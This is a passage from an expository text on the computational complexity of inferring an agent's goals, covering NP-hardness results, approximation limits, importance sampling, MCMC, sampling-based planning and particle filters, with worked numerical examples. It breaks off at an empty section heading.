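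He also objected that these models are too narrow because they allow the agent only one goal at a time. The boy in the kitchen, for example, wants both to satisfy his hunger and to eat something sweet. If many goals jointly influence each action, the observer must infer them together, and the treewidth grows with the number of goals.

### What it means to be NP-hard

Computer scientists usually count an algorithm as efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, compare n² with 2ⁿ for a machine that takes a hundredth of a millisecond per step. For an input of size 50, n² steps take 25 milliseconds and 2ⁿ steps take more than 350 years.

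The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but this is true only if P and NP are different, which was still an open question in early December 2026.

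Blokpoel proved that inverse planning with several simultaneous goals is NP-hard. His proof translates 3SAT, an NP-hard problem, into goal inference. A 3SAT problem consists of yes-or-no variables and a list of conditions, each of which is met if at least one of up to three variables has the right value. The task is to decide whether any assignment of values meets every condition. In the translation, each variable becomes a goal that the agent either has or lacks, and each condition becomes an action that the agent takes if, and only if, the condition is met. The observer sees the agent take all of the actions and must find a combination of goals that explains them.

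Blokpoel's small example has five goals and two actions. The agent takes the first action if it has goal 1, lacks goal 2 or lacks goal 3. It takes the second if it has goal 3, has goal 4 or lacks goal 5. Observing each action rules out four of the 32 combinations of goals, so 24 remain and finding one is easy. With hundreds of goals and actions, a fast method that always found an explanation when one existed would also solve 3SAT.

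This result is compatible with a running time of G × B × T, which is proportional to the number of hypotheses, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description. A short description can list 40 separate goals, which form a trillion combinations. Listing every combination as a separate goal would not help, since the description itself would then be exponentially long.

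The proof also shows that simulating planners is not the only source of difficulty, because it specifies the probability of each action and the observer never has to run a planner. Assuming that the agent has a small planning budget reduces the computation needed to test each hypothesis, but does not make a good combination easier to find. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance, but most of the instances an observer encounters could still be easy.

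### Which restrictions help

*A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference* (Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, 2013) confirmed that inverse planning is intractable in general and analysed which features of a problem make it intractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise the results for five features, each of which has a value in the story of the boy in the kitchen.

| Feature | Value in the kitchen story |
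|---|---|
| Number of observed actions | 3 (search, search, eat) |
| Number of goal variables | 2 (hunger, sweetness) |
| Possible values per action | 2 (search or eat) |
| Possible values per goal, at most | 3 (levels of hunger) |
| Probability of the best explanation | 0.6 (a little hungry and wants something sweet) |

Inference counts as tractable under a restriction if its running time grows exponentially, or worse, only with the restricted features and polynomially with the rest of the input. Two combinations of restrictions are known to achieve this:

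- few goal variables, with few possible values each
- few possible values per goal, and a best explanation with a probability close to 1

The first combination limits the number of hypotheses directly. It has to limit both the number of goals and the number of values per goal, because three goals with 1,000 possible values each give a billion hypotheses, and 40 yes-or-no goals give about a trillion. The second combination helps because a highly probable explanation leaves little probability for its rivals. If the best explanation has a probability of 0.9, all the others share 0.1. However, the observer may not know in advance that such an explanation exists.

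Inference remains intractable even when there are few observed actions, few values per action and few goal variables. It also remains intractable if the values per goal are few instead of the goal variables. No result was known for the case in which the only restriction is that the best explanation is highly probable.

The 2010 thesis concluded that a small number of goals was sufficient by itself. The proofs in Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues' *Supplementary material* to a paper of the same title assume a fixed limit on the number of values any variable can take, and the thesis's conclusion depended on this assumption. The later analysis drops it, so the number of values per goal becomes a separate condition.

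Zeppi and Blokpoel used these results to examine the philosopher Zawidzki's explanation of how people understand each other so quickly, which is that imitation, teaching and social norms make people's behaviour more uniform and therefore easier to interpret. Such influences could plausibly reduce the number of actions people choose from, or the number of goals they pursue at once. But every set of restrictions known to make inference tractable requires each goal to have few possible values, and Zeppi and Blokpoel found no social mechanism that would ensure this. People could share most of their possible intentions and still have a vast number of them. An observer might consider only the relevant ones, but selecting those is also a hard problem.

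### The best explanation and the most probable goal

These results are about finding the single most probable combination of goals. An observer who is also unsure of the agent's world model usually wants the total probability of each goal across all the world models. The most probable combination may not include the most probable goal. Suppose goal A and one world model have a joint probability of 0.36, and A has zero probability with every other model, while goal B has a joint probability of 0.16 with each of four other models. The most probable combination includes A, but B is the more probable goal, at 0.64.

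*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) shows that the two tasks are hard in different ways. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with a table of probabilities showing how each depends on certain others, and inverse planning is a special case of inference in such a network. If a proposed explanation assigns a value to every unobserved variable, calculating its joint probability with the observations is quick, because it only requires multiplying the relevant entries. Choosing an explanation is harder because there may be exponentially many. Deciding whether any of them exceeds a given joint probability is NP-complete, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP.

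Deciding whether the probability of a goal exceeds a threshold is a counting problem, so no single combination of values is enough to determine the answer. It is among the hardest problems in a class called PP, which contains all of NP. A typical PP problem is to decide whether more than half of all possible true-or-false assignments to a formula's variables satisfy the formula. Testing random assignments does not reliably answer this, because the majority can be so narrow that detecting it would take exponentially many tests.

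Finding the most probable goal when the world model is unknown combines both tasks, because the observer must sum over world models for each goal and then pick the goal with the largest total. In general, this is at least as hard as either task alone. Kwisthout reports that it remains NP-hard even in polytrees, networks in which no two variables are connected by more than one path. If there are only a few possible goals, the observer can evaluate each one, and the main remaining difficulty is the sum over world models.

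### Whether approximation removes the difficulty

Cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models often respond to intractability results by saying that people only approximate the answers, which is much easier than calculating them exactly. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij accept that people probably approximate, but argue that the models remain intractable because approximating the answer is generally intractable too.

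They cite three results about Bayesian networks in general. Shimony proved in 1994 that finding the most probable explanation is NP-hard. Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that finding one with nearly the highest probability is also NP-hard. Shimony's work also shows that it is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability, given the observations, is at least q, for any q between 0 and 1, so lowering q from 0.9 to 0.01 does not make the general problem tractable.

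The translation from 3SAT shows why accepting an approximate answer may not make the problem easier. A combination of goals that explains 99 out of 100 actions has a probability of zero, because the agent would never have taken the remaining action. An algorithm guaranteed to find an explanation at least a thousandth as probable as the best one would therefore have to find a combination that explains every action whenever one exists. This would solve the original 3SAT problem.

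Blokpoel adds that if people do use an approximate method, that method is a more accurate model of their thinking than the exact calculation, so researchers should describe it explicitly and check whether it is tractable. He also quotes Gigerenzer and colleagues, who reject all NP-hard models of the mind, including approximations to inference in Bayesian networks.

In practice, sampling programs often run quickly and give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues agree, and attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the program. The model covers every possible input, but the program performs well only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. They want researchers to identify what restrictions those inputs satisfy and prove that these make the problem tractable. Small treewidth is one such restriction, and it makes even the exact calculation tractable. Bayesian models can therefore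 remain defensible if researchers state which inputs they apply to.

The argument refutes the claim that approximation makes the general problem tractable, but it does not show that approximate methods often fail in practice. The agent in the 3SAT translation acts with complete certainty on arbitrary combinations of goals, and few real agents are likely to do this. A sampling method with no general guarantee might work well on ordinary behaviour. Whether it does depends on what ordinary behaviour is like, which cannot be determined from complexity theory.

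### When sampling is provably efficient

*The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) collects the conditions under which random sampling comes with a guarantee. The guarantee depends partly on how the observer measures error. An absolute error of at most 0.05 means that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true probability. A relative error of at most 5 per cent is a stricter standard for small probabilities. If the true probability is 0.001, an estimate of zero meets the absolute standard but not the relative one.

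In the table, "efficient" means that sampling takes time polynomial in the size of the network when the listed quantities stay within fixed limits. The negative results assume that no efficient randomised algorithm exists for NP-hard problems.

| Probability to estimate | Type of error | Quantities with fixed limits | Efficient sampling possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any observation | Absolute | Size of error | Yes |
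| Before any observation | Relative | Size of error | No |
| Given the observations | Absolute | Size of error, number of observations | No |
| Given the observations | Absolute | Size of error, improbability of the observations | Yes |
| Given the observations | Relative | Size of error, number of observations, local variance bound | Yes |

Before seeing any actions, the observer can run the model forwards. It draws a goal and a world model from their prior probabilities, simulates the agent and records what happens. The fraction of runs that produce a particular outcome estimates that outcome's probability. The number of runs needed for a given absolute error does not depend on the number of hypotheses, so this method works even with a trillion possible worlds.

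Observations make the task much harder. In rejection sampling, the simplest method, the observer discards every run in which the simulated agent's actions differ from the real agent's. Enough runs remain if the observed actions are fairly probable, but if each of 20 actions had a probability of 0.5, only about one run in a million matches. More sophisticated methods cannot avoid the problem in every case. Kwisthout cites a 1993 proof by Dagum and Luby that, even when only one variable has been observed, no polynomial-time method can guarantee an absolute error below 0.5 unless P = NP. That limit is very lenient, since an observer who always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

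The local variance bound in the last row measures how strongly a variable can depend on the variables that influence it directly. For each variable, it is the largest ratio between the highest and lowest probabilities that any one value can have as those influences change. In the coffee and tea example, the agent walks left with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on its goal and beliefs, so the ratio is 9. Doubling β from 1.1 to 2.2 raises it to about 81. If the agent never made a mistake, the lower probability would be zero and the ratio would have no finite bound. The guarantee is therefore strongest for agents whose behaviour is fairly random, although their individual actions reveal less about their goals.

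Even a small ratio is not enough if there are many observations. This is a serious limitation for goal inference, because every action is a new observation. A longer sequence of actions is also less probable, which weakens the guarantee for rejection sampling. Dagum and Chavez found another condition, based on the product of the strengths of all the dependencies that remain once the observations are known. But Kwisthout points out that the observer normally cannot calculate this product beforehand, because that requires the probabilities the sampling is meant to estimate.

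The efficiency of exact inference depends on treewidth and the number of values per variable, while sampling is efficient under different conditions. An observer tracking an agent that can switch between three goals for 20 steps needs 171 comparisons to find the most probable sequence of goals. Rejection sampling on the same problem could take millions of runs to match the agent's actions once if those actions were improbable. Conversely, sampling can work well in a densely connected network where exact inference is infeasible, provided that the observations are few and the dependencies weak.

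## What random sampling saves and what it does not

An observer with too many hypotheses to examine can examine a random sample of them instead, a method called Monte Carlo estimation. It works like an opinion poll, whose accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

Suppose an agent is about to cross a building with 20 doors. The observer knows which exit the agent wants to reach but not which doors it believes are locked, and gives each door a probability of 1/2, independently of the others. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible world models. To predict whether the agent will first turn left, the observer draws N world models at random from this prior, simulates the agent's planning under each, and counts how often the simulated agent turns left. If the true probability is p, the typical error of the estimate is

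standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

The error is largest at p = 0.5, where 100 draws give an error of 0.05 and 10,000 draws give 0.005. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes a hundred times as many draws. For a given p and number of draws, the error does not depend on the number of possible worlds.

This prediction requires only draws from the prior, which are easy to make. Once the agent has acted, the observer needs draws from the posterior and usually has no direct way to make them.

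### Weighting the draws

Importance sampling draws hypotheses from a different distribution, the proposal distribution q, and corrects for the difference by giving each draw an importance weight. If draw i consists of goal gᵢ and world model mᵢ, its weight is

wᵢ = P(gᵢ) × P(mᵢ) × P(actions | gᵢ, mᵢ) / q(gᵢ, mᵢ)

The observer then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so the normalised weights Wᵢ add up to 1. The estimated probability of a goal is the total normalised weight of the draws that contain it. The observer never has to sum over the full set of hypotheses.

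The simplest proposal distribution is the prior. The prior probabilities then cancel out of the formula, and the weight is just the likelihood. In the coffee and tea example, six draws from the prior might look like this after the observer has seen the agent walk left:

| Goal | Agent believes coffee is on the | Weight (probability of walking left) | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | left | 0.9 | 0.30 |
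| Tea | left | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Tea | left | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Coffee | left | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Tea | right | 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Tea | left | 0.1 | 0.03 |

The two coffee draws have a total weight of 0.60, so the observer estimates the probability of coffee at 0.60. The exact answer is 0.74, and an error of this size is normal with so few draws. Half of the draws contribute almost nothing. The effective sample size measures this loss:

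effective sample size = 1 / (W₁² + W₂² + … + W_N²)

It equals N if all the weights are equal and 1 if one draw has all the weight. Here it is about 3.7.

*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) shows that the effective sample size is approximately N/ρ, where ρ is the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. In the coffee and tea example, ρ is 0.41/0.25 = 1.64, so 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 610. For any quantity between −1 and 1, the average squared error is at most 4ρ/N. The error still falls in proportion to 1/√N, but ρ can be enormous when the posterior differs greatly from the proposal.

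### How the cost depends on what the actions reveal

A standard measure of that difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the proposal:

D = Σ_h P(h | actions) × ln[P(h | actions) / q(h)]

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a goal paired with a world model, and ln is the natural logarithm. To compute D, the observer divides each hypothesis's posterior probability by its probability under the proposal, takes the logarithm of each ratio, and averages the logarithms, weighted by posterior probability. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero.

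Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that the number of draws needed is about exp(D). This holds when the logarithm of the ratio is close to its average for most hypotheses drawn from the posterior. With exp(D + t) draws, the average error in the probability of any event is at most

e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log ratio > D + t/2)

With only exp(D − t) draws, the estimate of at least one quantity will probably be badly wrong. The first result assumes that the observer knows the ratios exactly, but a similar result holds for normalised weights. The bounds are loose, so the theorem gives only the order of magnitude of the number of draws needed.

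Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, gives a simple reason why fewer draws cannot work. The weights on N draws diverge most from equal weights when one draw has all the weight, and that divergence is ln N. If the posterior diverges from the proposal by more than ln N, no weighting of N draws can represent the difference.

Suppose the agent now walks through the building, and its route shows with certainty what it believes about 3 of the 20 doors. Perhaps it headed straight for one door and took long detours around two others. One world model in eight agrees with the route, so an observer who draws from the prior needs about 8 draws for each match. The theorem gives the same number, because each matching world model is now 8 times as probable as before, so D = ln 8 = 3 ln 2 and exp(D) = 8.

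| Beliefs revealed, out of 20 | D | Draws per match, exp(D) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.1 | 8 |
| 10 | 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.9 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 20 ln 2 ≈ 13.9 | 1,048,576 |

Each belief that the actions reveal doubles the number of draws needed per match. The remaining beliefs don't increase it, because they are as uncertain after the walk as before and each adds ln 1 = 0 to D. Eight draws per match would still be enough if the building had another thousand doors that made no difference to the agent's route. An exact method can ignore such doors too, but only if the observer first identifies them. Sanz-Alonso and Wang make the same point about statistical models with millions of parameters, whose effective dimension is often far smaller because the data depend on only some of them.

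Inferring the goal adds to D in the same way as inferring a belief. If ten goals are equally probable before the observer sees the actions, and the actions single out one of them, D rises by ln 10 and the observer needs ten times as many draws.

A match takes eight draws on average, but eight draws contain no match 34 per cent of the time. Estimating a probability about the other 17 doors to within about 0.05 takes around 100 matches, or 800 draws. When the route reveals all 20 beliefs, random sampling is worse than checking every world model in turn, because a million or so random draws include many repeats and miss the right world model 37 per cent of the time.

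Sampling from the prior therefore needs few samples when behaviour is weak evidence about the agent and many when it is strong evidence. Real actions usually fall in between, since they make a belief more probable without proving it. Suppose that at each door the agent makes a choice that has a probability of 0.9 under one belief and 0.1 under the other. The observer's probability for the better-fitting belief then rises from 0.5 to 0.9 at each of the 20 doors, which gives D ≈ 7.4 and exp(D) ≈ 1,600. For a more reliable agent, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, exp(D) is about 340,000. Doubling β from 1.1 to 2.2 made the agent more reliable in this way in the coffee and tea example.

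With 20 doors, these figures are rough. In the 0.9 case, the logarithm of the ratio typically varies by about 3 either side of its average, or a factor of about 20 in the number of draws. A calculation based on the variance of the weights gives about 20,000 draws instead of 1,600. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that D grows in proportion to the number of independent facts, while the variation grows only with the square root of that number. In large problems, the variance calculation can therefore greatly overestimate the number of draws needed.

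### When the weights look healthy but are wrong

An observer cannot usually calculate D in advance, because that requires the posterior. Checking the weights instead can be misleading. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case in which the proposal gives N hypotheses equal probability, but one hypothesis has just over half of the posterior probability and the others share the rest equally. Suppose N is a million. Until the observer draws that one hypothesis, all the weights are identical and the effective sample size is at its maximum, yet the estimate leaves out half of the posterior.

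The exp(D) law fails here as well. D is about 6.2, so exp(D) is about 500, but finding the special hypothesis takes about a million draws. The ratio of posterior to proposal is about 500,000 for the special hypothesis and 1/2 for every other, so its logarithm is never close to its average, D. Something similar could happen in goal inference if one precise set of beliefs made the agent's whole route almost certain, while a huge number of vaguer explanations each gave it a small probability.

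Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove that a common test, which stops sampling when the estimated variance is small enough, is unreliable in general. In one of their examples, the estimated error stayed fairly small over a run of up to a million draws, although the actual error showed that the estimate had not yet settled. They suggest repeating the sampling several times and averaging the largest weight's share of the total weight. An average above, say, 1 per cent is a warning that there are too few draws. They expect this test to work in many natural cases, but it fails in the example of the single special hypothesis.

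### Choosing where to draw

The number of draws needed depends on the proposal as well as on the posterior. For the route that reveals all 20 beliefs, the observer might guess from each detour that the agent believes the door in front of it is locked, and draw that belief with a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5. If all the guesses are right, D falls from 20 ln 2 to 20 ln(1/0.9) ≈ 2.1, and the observer needs about 8 draws per match instead of a million.

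Each wrong guess multiplies the number of draws needed by 9, because the proposal gives the right belief a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9. With six wrong guesses out of 20, the observer needs more than four million draws and would have done better to use the prior. If the proposal rules out the right belief, no number of draws will find it. A proposal should therefore be less confident than the evidence seems to justify.

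A good proposal needs more than a single good explanation. *Beyond exponential tilting* (Li, Reimann and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate the probability of very rare events in noisy physical systems. The standard proposal finds the most probable way for the event to happen and centres the draws there. This is much better than direct sampling, but the relative error for a given number of draws still grows as the noise shrinks and the event becomes rarer. If the proposal also follows the shape of the region around the most probable case, the relative error shrinks instead. The paper proves this in two ways, one using variance and the other using the exp(D) law, and both give the same rates. The method requires detailed knowledge of a smooth boundary around the event, which someone inferring an agent's goals and beliefs rarely has.

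The ideal proposal is the posterior itself, for which D is zero, but an observer who had the posterior would already have the answer. Practical methods approach it gradually, either by adding evidence a little at a time, as particle filters do, or by learning from earlier cases which hypotheses to propose.

### Moving from one hypothesis to the next

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids the need for a good overall proposal. The observer starts with any hypothesis and repeatedly considers a small random change, such as reversing one belief. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood for the current hypothesis and for the changed one. It accepts the change if the new product is larger, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one. In the long run, the share of steps at each hypothesis equals its posterior probability, if the changes can eventually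 lead from any hypothesis to any other.

Markov chain Monte Carlo can take much less computation than drawing from the prior. In the example with 20 doors, where each choice has a probability of 0.9 under one belief and 0.1 under the other, the observer always accepts a change to the better-fitting belief and accepts the reverse change one time in nine. It takes an average of 72 proposed changes to consider every belief at least once, and by then the current hypothesis is about as good as a draw from the posterior. Importance sampling needs about 1,600 draws from the prior. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 instead, importance sampling needs 340,000 draws, but Markov chain Monte Carlo still needs only about 72 steps. Each step requires the observer to simulate the agent's planning under the changed hypothesis.

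Random sampling saves computation only when partly correct hypotheses explain the actions better than wholly wrong ones. If the actions were impossible unless all 20 beliefs in a hypothesis were right, getting 19 right would be no better than getting none right, and small changes would not guide the search toward the correct hypothesis. The hard cases from complexity theory are like this.

Sampling can also get stuck when two good explanations are separated by bad ones. In the coffee and tea example, suppose the agent has walked left ten times. Either it wants coffee and believes coffee is on the left, or it wants tea and believes tea is on the left, with posterior probabilities very close to 0.8 and 0.2. An observer who starts with the tea explanation and changes one thing at a time must first change either the goal or the belief. Either change implies that the agent walked the wrong way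 all ten times, so the observer would accept the change of goal with a probability of about one in 3.5 billion and the change of belief with a probability of about one in 870 million. In any run of realistic length, the observer would keep the tea explanation and conclude that the agent certainly wants tea.

The observer can fix this here by proposing to change the goal and the belief together. It always accepts such a change from tea to coffee and accepts the reverse change one time in four, so it soon visits both explanations in the right proportions. But this only works if the observer knows which parts of a hypothesis have to change together. Drawing from the prior avoids this problem because each draw is independent of the last, and with only four combinations, both explanations turn up quickly.

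### Planning with sampled worlds

Sampling also reduces the computation needed to simulate a planner. This matters when the agent is itself unsure about the world, because it must choose actions that work reasonably well across many possible situations.

Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2002), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, assume the planner has a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. From the current state, the planner tries each of k actions C times in the simulator, then repeats this from each resulting state, to a depth of H steps. It then works back from the end, averaging over the C outcomes of each action and choosing the action with the highest average. The running time is proportional to (kC)^H and does not depend on the number of states. A small sample gives little information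 about which states may come next, but it is enough to estimate the average value of an action, which is all the planner needs.

The tree still grows exponentially with depth, which is a serious limitation. With two actions and three samples of each, a tree five steps deep ends in 7,776 states, and one ten steps deep ends in about 60 million. Kearns and colleagues also prove that this growth is unavoidable in general. They consider a planner that chooses left or right H times, with a reward at only one of the 2^H endpoints. Any planner that learns about the problem only through the simulator must try a large share of the endpoints to find the reward. With 20 choices there are about a million endpoints, the same as the number of world models for 20 doors. Random sampling does not help in either case if only one possibility is the right one.

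The 2002 algorithm assumes that the planner can see the current state. When it cannot, the problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) presents POMCP, an algorithm for such problems that samples possible current states as well as outcomes. Each simulation starts from a state drawn from the agent's current beliefs, then plays out a sequence of actions and observations. POMCP records the average reward that followed each sequence and uses these averages to choose which actions to try in later simulations. It also gives rarely tried actions a bonus, so that it doesn't settle on one action too early.

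One test of POMCP was the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a 10 by 10 grid. The game has about 10¹⁸ possible states, but POMCP sank all the ships more than 50 moves faster on average than random play. Most of this improvement came from sampling possible ship positions, since a simpler method that sampled positions without building a search tree did almost as well. The search tree mattered more in a version of Pac-Man with limited vision and about 10⁵⁶ states. With no knowledge of good tactics, POMCP averaged 260 points there, compared with 130 for the simpler method. POMCP needed at most a few seconds of computation.

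Planning in such large problems is feasible because the planner draws worlds from its current beliefs and averages over them, as the observer did when predicting the agent's first turn. The planner has to match samples to evidence only when a new observation arrives. POMCP then simulates its last action in sampled worlds and keeps those that produce the observation it actually received. In Battleship, the only possible observations are a hit and a miss, so a single step seldom rules out nearly all of the samples. The samples can still run out over many steps, and Silver and Veness had to add altered copies of those that remained.

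An observer who simulates an agent of this kind has to repeat the agent's simulations for every goal and set of beliefs the observer considers. Sampling reduces the computation needed for each plan, but the observer still has to limit the number of hypotheses.

### How many samples a decision needs

An observer often needs to choose an action without needing an exact probability. Someone who has seen the agent walk left and wants to hand it the right drink only has to decide between coffee and tea. An observer who uses the full posterior always chooses coffee and is right 74 per cent of the time. One who draws a single hypothesis from the posterior and acts on it is right 62 per cent of the time. A majority vote among three draws raises this to 66 per cent, and a vote among five raises it to 69 per cent.

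This is a relatively bad case for small samples. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) shows that extra draws help most when the better option has a probability of about 0.7. Near 0.5, even the full posterior is little better than guessing, and near 1, the first draw is nearly always right. If every probability is equally likely, a guess is right half of the time, one draw two thirds of the time and the full posterior three quarters of the time.

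Drawing more samples also takes time that could go towards the next decision. Vul and colleagues calculated how many draws give the highest total reward over many decisions. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, a single draw is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as drawing a sample. If wrong choices carry no penalty and acting takes less than twice as long as drawing a sample, guessing is best. The best number of draws rises with the number of options, and was as high as 75 in the cases they tested with 32 options.

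They proposed this as an explanation of why people's judgements often look like single draws from a posterior. In 25 earlier experiments on guessing which of two outcomes would occur, people behaved as if they used more samples when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61. However, the number of samples was inferred from how often people chose the better option, and the experiments differed in many other ways.

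These calculations assume that each sample is an exact and independent draw from the posterior. Producing such a draw can take a lot of computation, even when a decision needs only one. Vul and colleagues point out that one draw may take many steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and that successive steps are not independent. Drawing from the prior can also take many attempts. In the building with 20 doors, one exact draw takes about 8 attempts if the route reveals 3 beliefs, and about a million if it reveals all 20.

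Small samples are also unsafe when an improbable hypothesis would make the chosen action disastrous. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, use the example of Russian roulette with a six-shot revolver. Five outcomes in six bring a small thrill, so someone who imagines only a few outcomes may never imagine the fatal one. It takes 51 samples to be 99.99 per cent sure of declining the game. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, it takes almost 700,000 samples to have an even chance of noticing it. Yet that risk is far too great to ignore if the loss is a billion times as large as the ordinary gains and losses.

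Their remedy is importance sampling with a proposal that takes the stakes into account. For an outcome o with probability p(o) and utility u(o), the proposal is

q(o) ∝ p(o) × |u(o) − average utility|

In both examples, this formula assigns half of all draws to the disaster. The importance weights then keep the disaster from counting for more than it should. With a one-in-a-million risk, a single draw now has the same chance of including the disaster as almost 700,000 ordinary draws. For Russian roulette, 14 draws are as good as 51 ordinary ones. In practice the proposal can only be approximate, because the formula uses the average utility, which the decision-maker is trying to find out. Lieder and colleagues argue that people do something similar, and that this is why they overestimate how often extreme events happen.

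An observer inferring goals can likewise draw dangerous hypotheses more often than their probability warrants. Suppose the agent's route reveals 3 beliefs, and the agent will walk into danger only if it holds one particular combination of beliefs about 10 other doors, which has a probability of about one in a thousand. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that to estimate such a small probability with small relative error, the observer must calculate D from the posterior restricted to the dangerous cases. Here D rises from 3 ln 2 to 13 ln 2, and the number of draws needed from the prior rises from 8 to about 8,000. Fixing the 10 dangerous beliefs in half of the draws reduces the number needed to about 16, but the observer must already know which combination is dangerous.

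## Following an agent's goal as it acts

An observer who wants to help an agent needs to infer its goal while it is still acting. Repeating the whole inference after every action would waste the computation already done. A particle filter (also called sequential Monte Carlo) instead keeps a set of sampled hypotheses, or particles, and updates their importance weights with each new observation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed a particle filter called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to infer the goals of agents that plan with limited computation. Each particle contains a goal and one possible history of how an agent with that goal might have planned and acted so far. In effect, the observer runs simulated agents alongside the real one and gives more weight to those whose states match its state more closely.

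### The algorithm step by step

The observer first chooses the number of particles, k, and a resampling threshold, c. The main tests used 10 particles for each possible goal and c = 1/4.

1. Draw k goals from the prior. Put each one in a particle, together with the agent's starting state, an empty plan and a weight of 1.
2. Calculate the effective sample size of the weights. If it has fallen below c × k, resample the particles and rejuvenate them.
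3. In each particle, move the simulated agent to the state that its last action leads to.
4. If the particle's plan covers this state, keep the plan. Otherwise draw a planning budget, search from this state and add the result to the plan.
5. Take the next action from the plan.
6. Multiply the particle's weight by the probability of the new observation if the real agent were in the same state as the simulated one.
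7. Divide each weight by the total. The probability of a goal is now the total weight of the particles that contain it. When the next observation arrives, return to step 2.

Step 4 saves most of the computation, because few particles need a new search at any one time. In the Doors, Keys and Gems puzzle, SIPS visited about 2,100 states per run. With an average budget of 38 states per search, that is equivalent to about 55 searches, or fewer than two for each of the 30 particles.

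The probabilities in step 6 come from noise in the observations. The simulated agents always follow their plans, so with perfect observations a particle's weight would drop to zero at its first wrong step. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore assumed that each coordinate of the observed position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 squares, and that each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a door is locked, has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. If a simulated agent is d squares away from the observed position, its particle's weight is multiplied by exp(−8d²) relative to a particle in the right place. Being one square off therefore divides the weight by about 3,000, while being wrong about whether a door is locked divides it by only 19.

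Suppose there are three gems and six particles, two for each gem. The agent moves right, right again and then up.

| Goal | Plan | Weight after first move | After second | After third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | up, up, up | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Red | right, up, up | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yellow | right, right, then a new search adds up | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Yellow | right, right, right | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
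| Blue | down, down, down | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue | right, down, down | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros are rounded. Each particle's first mistake puts its simulated agent diagonally next to the real one, which divides the particle's weight by about nine million. Only one particle needs a new search, at the third move, because its plan ended after two steps.

The effective sample size falls from 4 to 2 to 1. With c = 1/4, the threshold is 1.5, so the observer resamples before the next observation and almost certainly ends up with six copies of the same yellow particle. If the agent wants the red gem and went right twice to get around a wall, none of the observer's particles has the correct goal any more.

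### How resampling loses goals

Resampling gives each particle a random number of copies that is, on average, proportional to its weight. Doucet, de Freitas and colleagues (2013) explain in *Rao-Blackwellised Particle Filtering for Dynamic Bayesian Networks* that, without resampling, the variance of the weights grows with time, and after a few steps one particle typically has almost all the weight. The observer would then spend nearly all its computation on particles with negligible weight.

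Copying works well for quantities that keep changing. A filter that tracks a moving object can recover from an early mistake, because the object's present position usually depends very little on where it was long ago. The copies also soon separate, because each one then moves randomly. *On Particle Methods for Parameter Estimation in State-Space Models* (Kantas, Doucet and colleagues, 2014) explains that the error can then stay bounded however long the filter runs.

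A fixed goal has neither advantage. The observer draws goals only at the start, and each round of resampling can remove goals but never add any. Suppose an observer starts with 1,000 distinct hypotheses and each observation rules out half of those that remain. There are 500 left after one observation, 31 after five and about one after ten. At that point the filter still holds 1,000 particles, but they are copies of the same hypothesis.

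Those figures are optimistic, because resampling also removes hypotheses by chance. Even if all 1,000 particles have equal weight, drawing 1,000 times at random with replacement misses about 37 per cent of them. Kantas and colleagues conclude that the filter eventually contains only one value for a quantity that never changes.

In goal inference, resampling is most likely to discard the true goal when the agent begins with a detour or a mistake. If the true goal has a probability of only 0.02 when the observer resamples, there is a 55 per cent chance that none of 30 particles will include it, compared with 0.2 per cent for 300 particles. Alanqary and colleagues used 100 particles per goal in their experiments on mistaken agents and averaged the results of 10 runs.

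When the list of goals is short, the observer can also keep every goal represented by resampling only among particles that have the same goal, but the number of particles then has to grow with the number of goals. If the observer fixes each particle's goal but still resamples across goals, a goal can still disappear. In *HINT-Blimp* (2026), which describes robotic blimps that infer a person's intent, each particle keeps one candidate goal throughout, so a goal that loses all its particles cannot return.

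### Bringing goals back

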